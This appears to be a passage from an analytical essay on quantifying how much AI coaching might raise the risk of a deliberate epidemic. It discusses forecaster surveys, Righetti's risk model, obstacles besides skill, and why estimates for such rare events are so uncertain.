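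Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how the risk would change if more novices succeeded in a future trial. The median forecast of a major outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7% if 25% of the novices with AI succeeded instead of 5%, and to 1.3% if 50% did. A fivefold increase in the success rate therefore roughly doubled the forecast, and a tenfold increase raised it about fourfold. Both results are about what you would get if novices accounted for a third of the present risk and AI helped nobody else. In Righetti's model, people without a biology PhD account for 30% of the risk. The match may be partly luck, since the forecasters were also considering accidents, but it suggests that they multiplied the risk from novices in much the same way as the model does.

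### When extra skill would not matter

AI would add little if the people who want to cause an epidemic were already able to. If each of the 20 people in the first example had a 90% chance of success, perfect help could only raise the number of epidemics from 18 a decade to 20. But 18 deliberate epidemics a decade would be hard to miss. So if people with the motive already have the ability, there must be almost none of them, and so the risk from AI coaching would be very small.

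Some groups may be closer to this position than loners are. Righetti leaves out well-resourced experts partly because they may already be capable, so AI would help them less. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni quotes Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson's complaint that the field is "overly focused" on a lone terrorist with a virus and neglects states and terrorist groups. Righetti agrees that other threats need their own analysis, so his totals don't measure all the biological risk from AI. A group that lacks one particular skill could gain a great deal from a model that supplies it.

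Most people who want mass death would probably prefer other weapons however easy disease became, for the reasons that make guns and bombs attractive, and AI makes those weapons easier too. But the 20 people in the example have already chosen disease, so extra skill can still raise their chance of success, whatever other attackers prefer. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technological limits rather than to a lack of motive. It argues that large numbers of people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available, which would put the ceiling far above 20 a decade. Few people are known to have wanted an epidemic, which gives little support to that claim but doesn't rule it out.

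Something other than a lack of skill might also stop the attackers. Suppose the police caught 19 of every 20 people in the example before they could act. There would be 0.01 attacks a decade without AI and 0.1 with it. The police would prevent most of the attacks, but AI would still multiply the rest by ten. Extra skill would make no difference only if the other obstacle stopped everyone or became harder to pass as skill spread.

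The Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought that new safeguards could bring the risk almost back to its 0.3% baseline. Their median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. This drop is only a forecast of how well the measures would work.

Impatience may be the most important of the other obstacles. From the survey's median answers, Righetti calculates that 63% of the science graduates who would succeed today are willing to work for at least a year, and 85% for at least six months. Most of those who start would give up sooner, so a modest improvement in skill might add little if it helped only the very persistent. Righetti concludes that AI would have to get novices through the work within three to six months to have a large effect.

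### Putting numbers on something that has never happened

Anterola and colleagues use the same kind of model, but they say plainly that it is limited in biology. Someone who misjudges cybercrime can correct the estimate using breach reports and controlled tests. Nobody can do this for an epidemic attack, because the number of attempts is close to zero, no one has observed a complete success, and the harm is hypothetical. Experts can make their guesses more careful, but they can't check them against outcomes, so Anterola and colleagues decline to put any figure on the biological risk.

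Waiting for evidence wouldn't help much, because a decade without an epidemic attack would be almost as likely even if AI had raised the annual risk sevenfold. At Righetti's baseline risk of 0.15% a year, the chance of such a decade is 98.5%. In his AI scenario, it is 90%.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that estimates for rare or new catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may give regulators a very broad range instead of a clear threshold. Righetti's results support this warning. Each reviewer gave low and high estimates, and the typical gap between them widened at each stage of the calculation, from about tenfold for the number of capable people to about a hundredfold for the chance of an epidemic and about a thousandfold for expected deaths.

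Carpenter and colleagues argue that a probability is meaningful only if analysts can describe the event it belongs to, and that with advanced AI, analysts may not have thought of all the events that matter. This objection applies less to Righetti, who defines his event precisely, than to anyone who treats his figure as the total risk. Carpenter and colleagues still want numerical estimates, and point out that the US government already asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks.

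Multiplying the probabilities can also bias the answer downwards. Someone estimating several probabilities in a row may forget that each applies only to people who have passed the earlier obstacles. A graduate who has mastered the laboratory work is probably more careful and determined than most, and so less likely to get caught. Righetti warned his reviewers about this error and raised his own estimate of the graduates' later success to allow for it. One reviewer replied that the two kinds of success were too intertwined to separate. Another countered that the person who handles the science may be terrible at keeping a secret.

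The estimated increase in risk is easier to defend than the estimated baseline, because it varies less. In the versions worked out above, skill alone multiplies the risk by about five to nine, while the baseline ranges from 0.003% to 0.17% a year. But the estimated increase depends on the assumption that AI makes novices about ten times as likely to succeed in the laboratory. Repeating the trial with newer models could test that assumption, whereas no experiment can measure the radicalization rate.

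### Why a rare attack can matter most

Righetti studies such an unlikely event because an epidemic could kill so many people. Adding half a percentage point to the yearly chance of an outbreak that kills 300,000 adds 1,500 expected deaths a year. Smaller biological attacks would have to become extremely common to add as many deaths. Even ten a year, each killing 100 people, would cause only 1,000 deaths.

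The worst epidemics, though unlikely, also account for most of the expected deaths. Righetti gives his reviewers an example in which an epidemic has a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing 100,000 and a 10% chance of killing ten million. He puts the average at 1.4 million deaths, but his figures give about 1.05 million, of which some 96% comes from the worst case. In a further scenario where AI also helps attackers find deadlier viruses, Righetti's yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000.

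Because the possible death toll is so large, a small error in the probability can greatly change the expected number of deaths. With the added skill but no added motive, multiplying Righetti's central values gives about 20,000 expected deaths a year, more than twice the average yearly toll of terrorism worldwide between 1970 and 2019. If only one person in a billion starts an attempt each year, the same calculation gives about 700, roughly a tenth of the terrorism toll.
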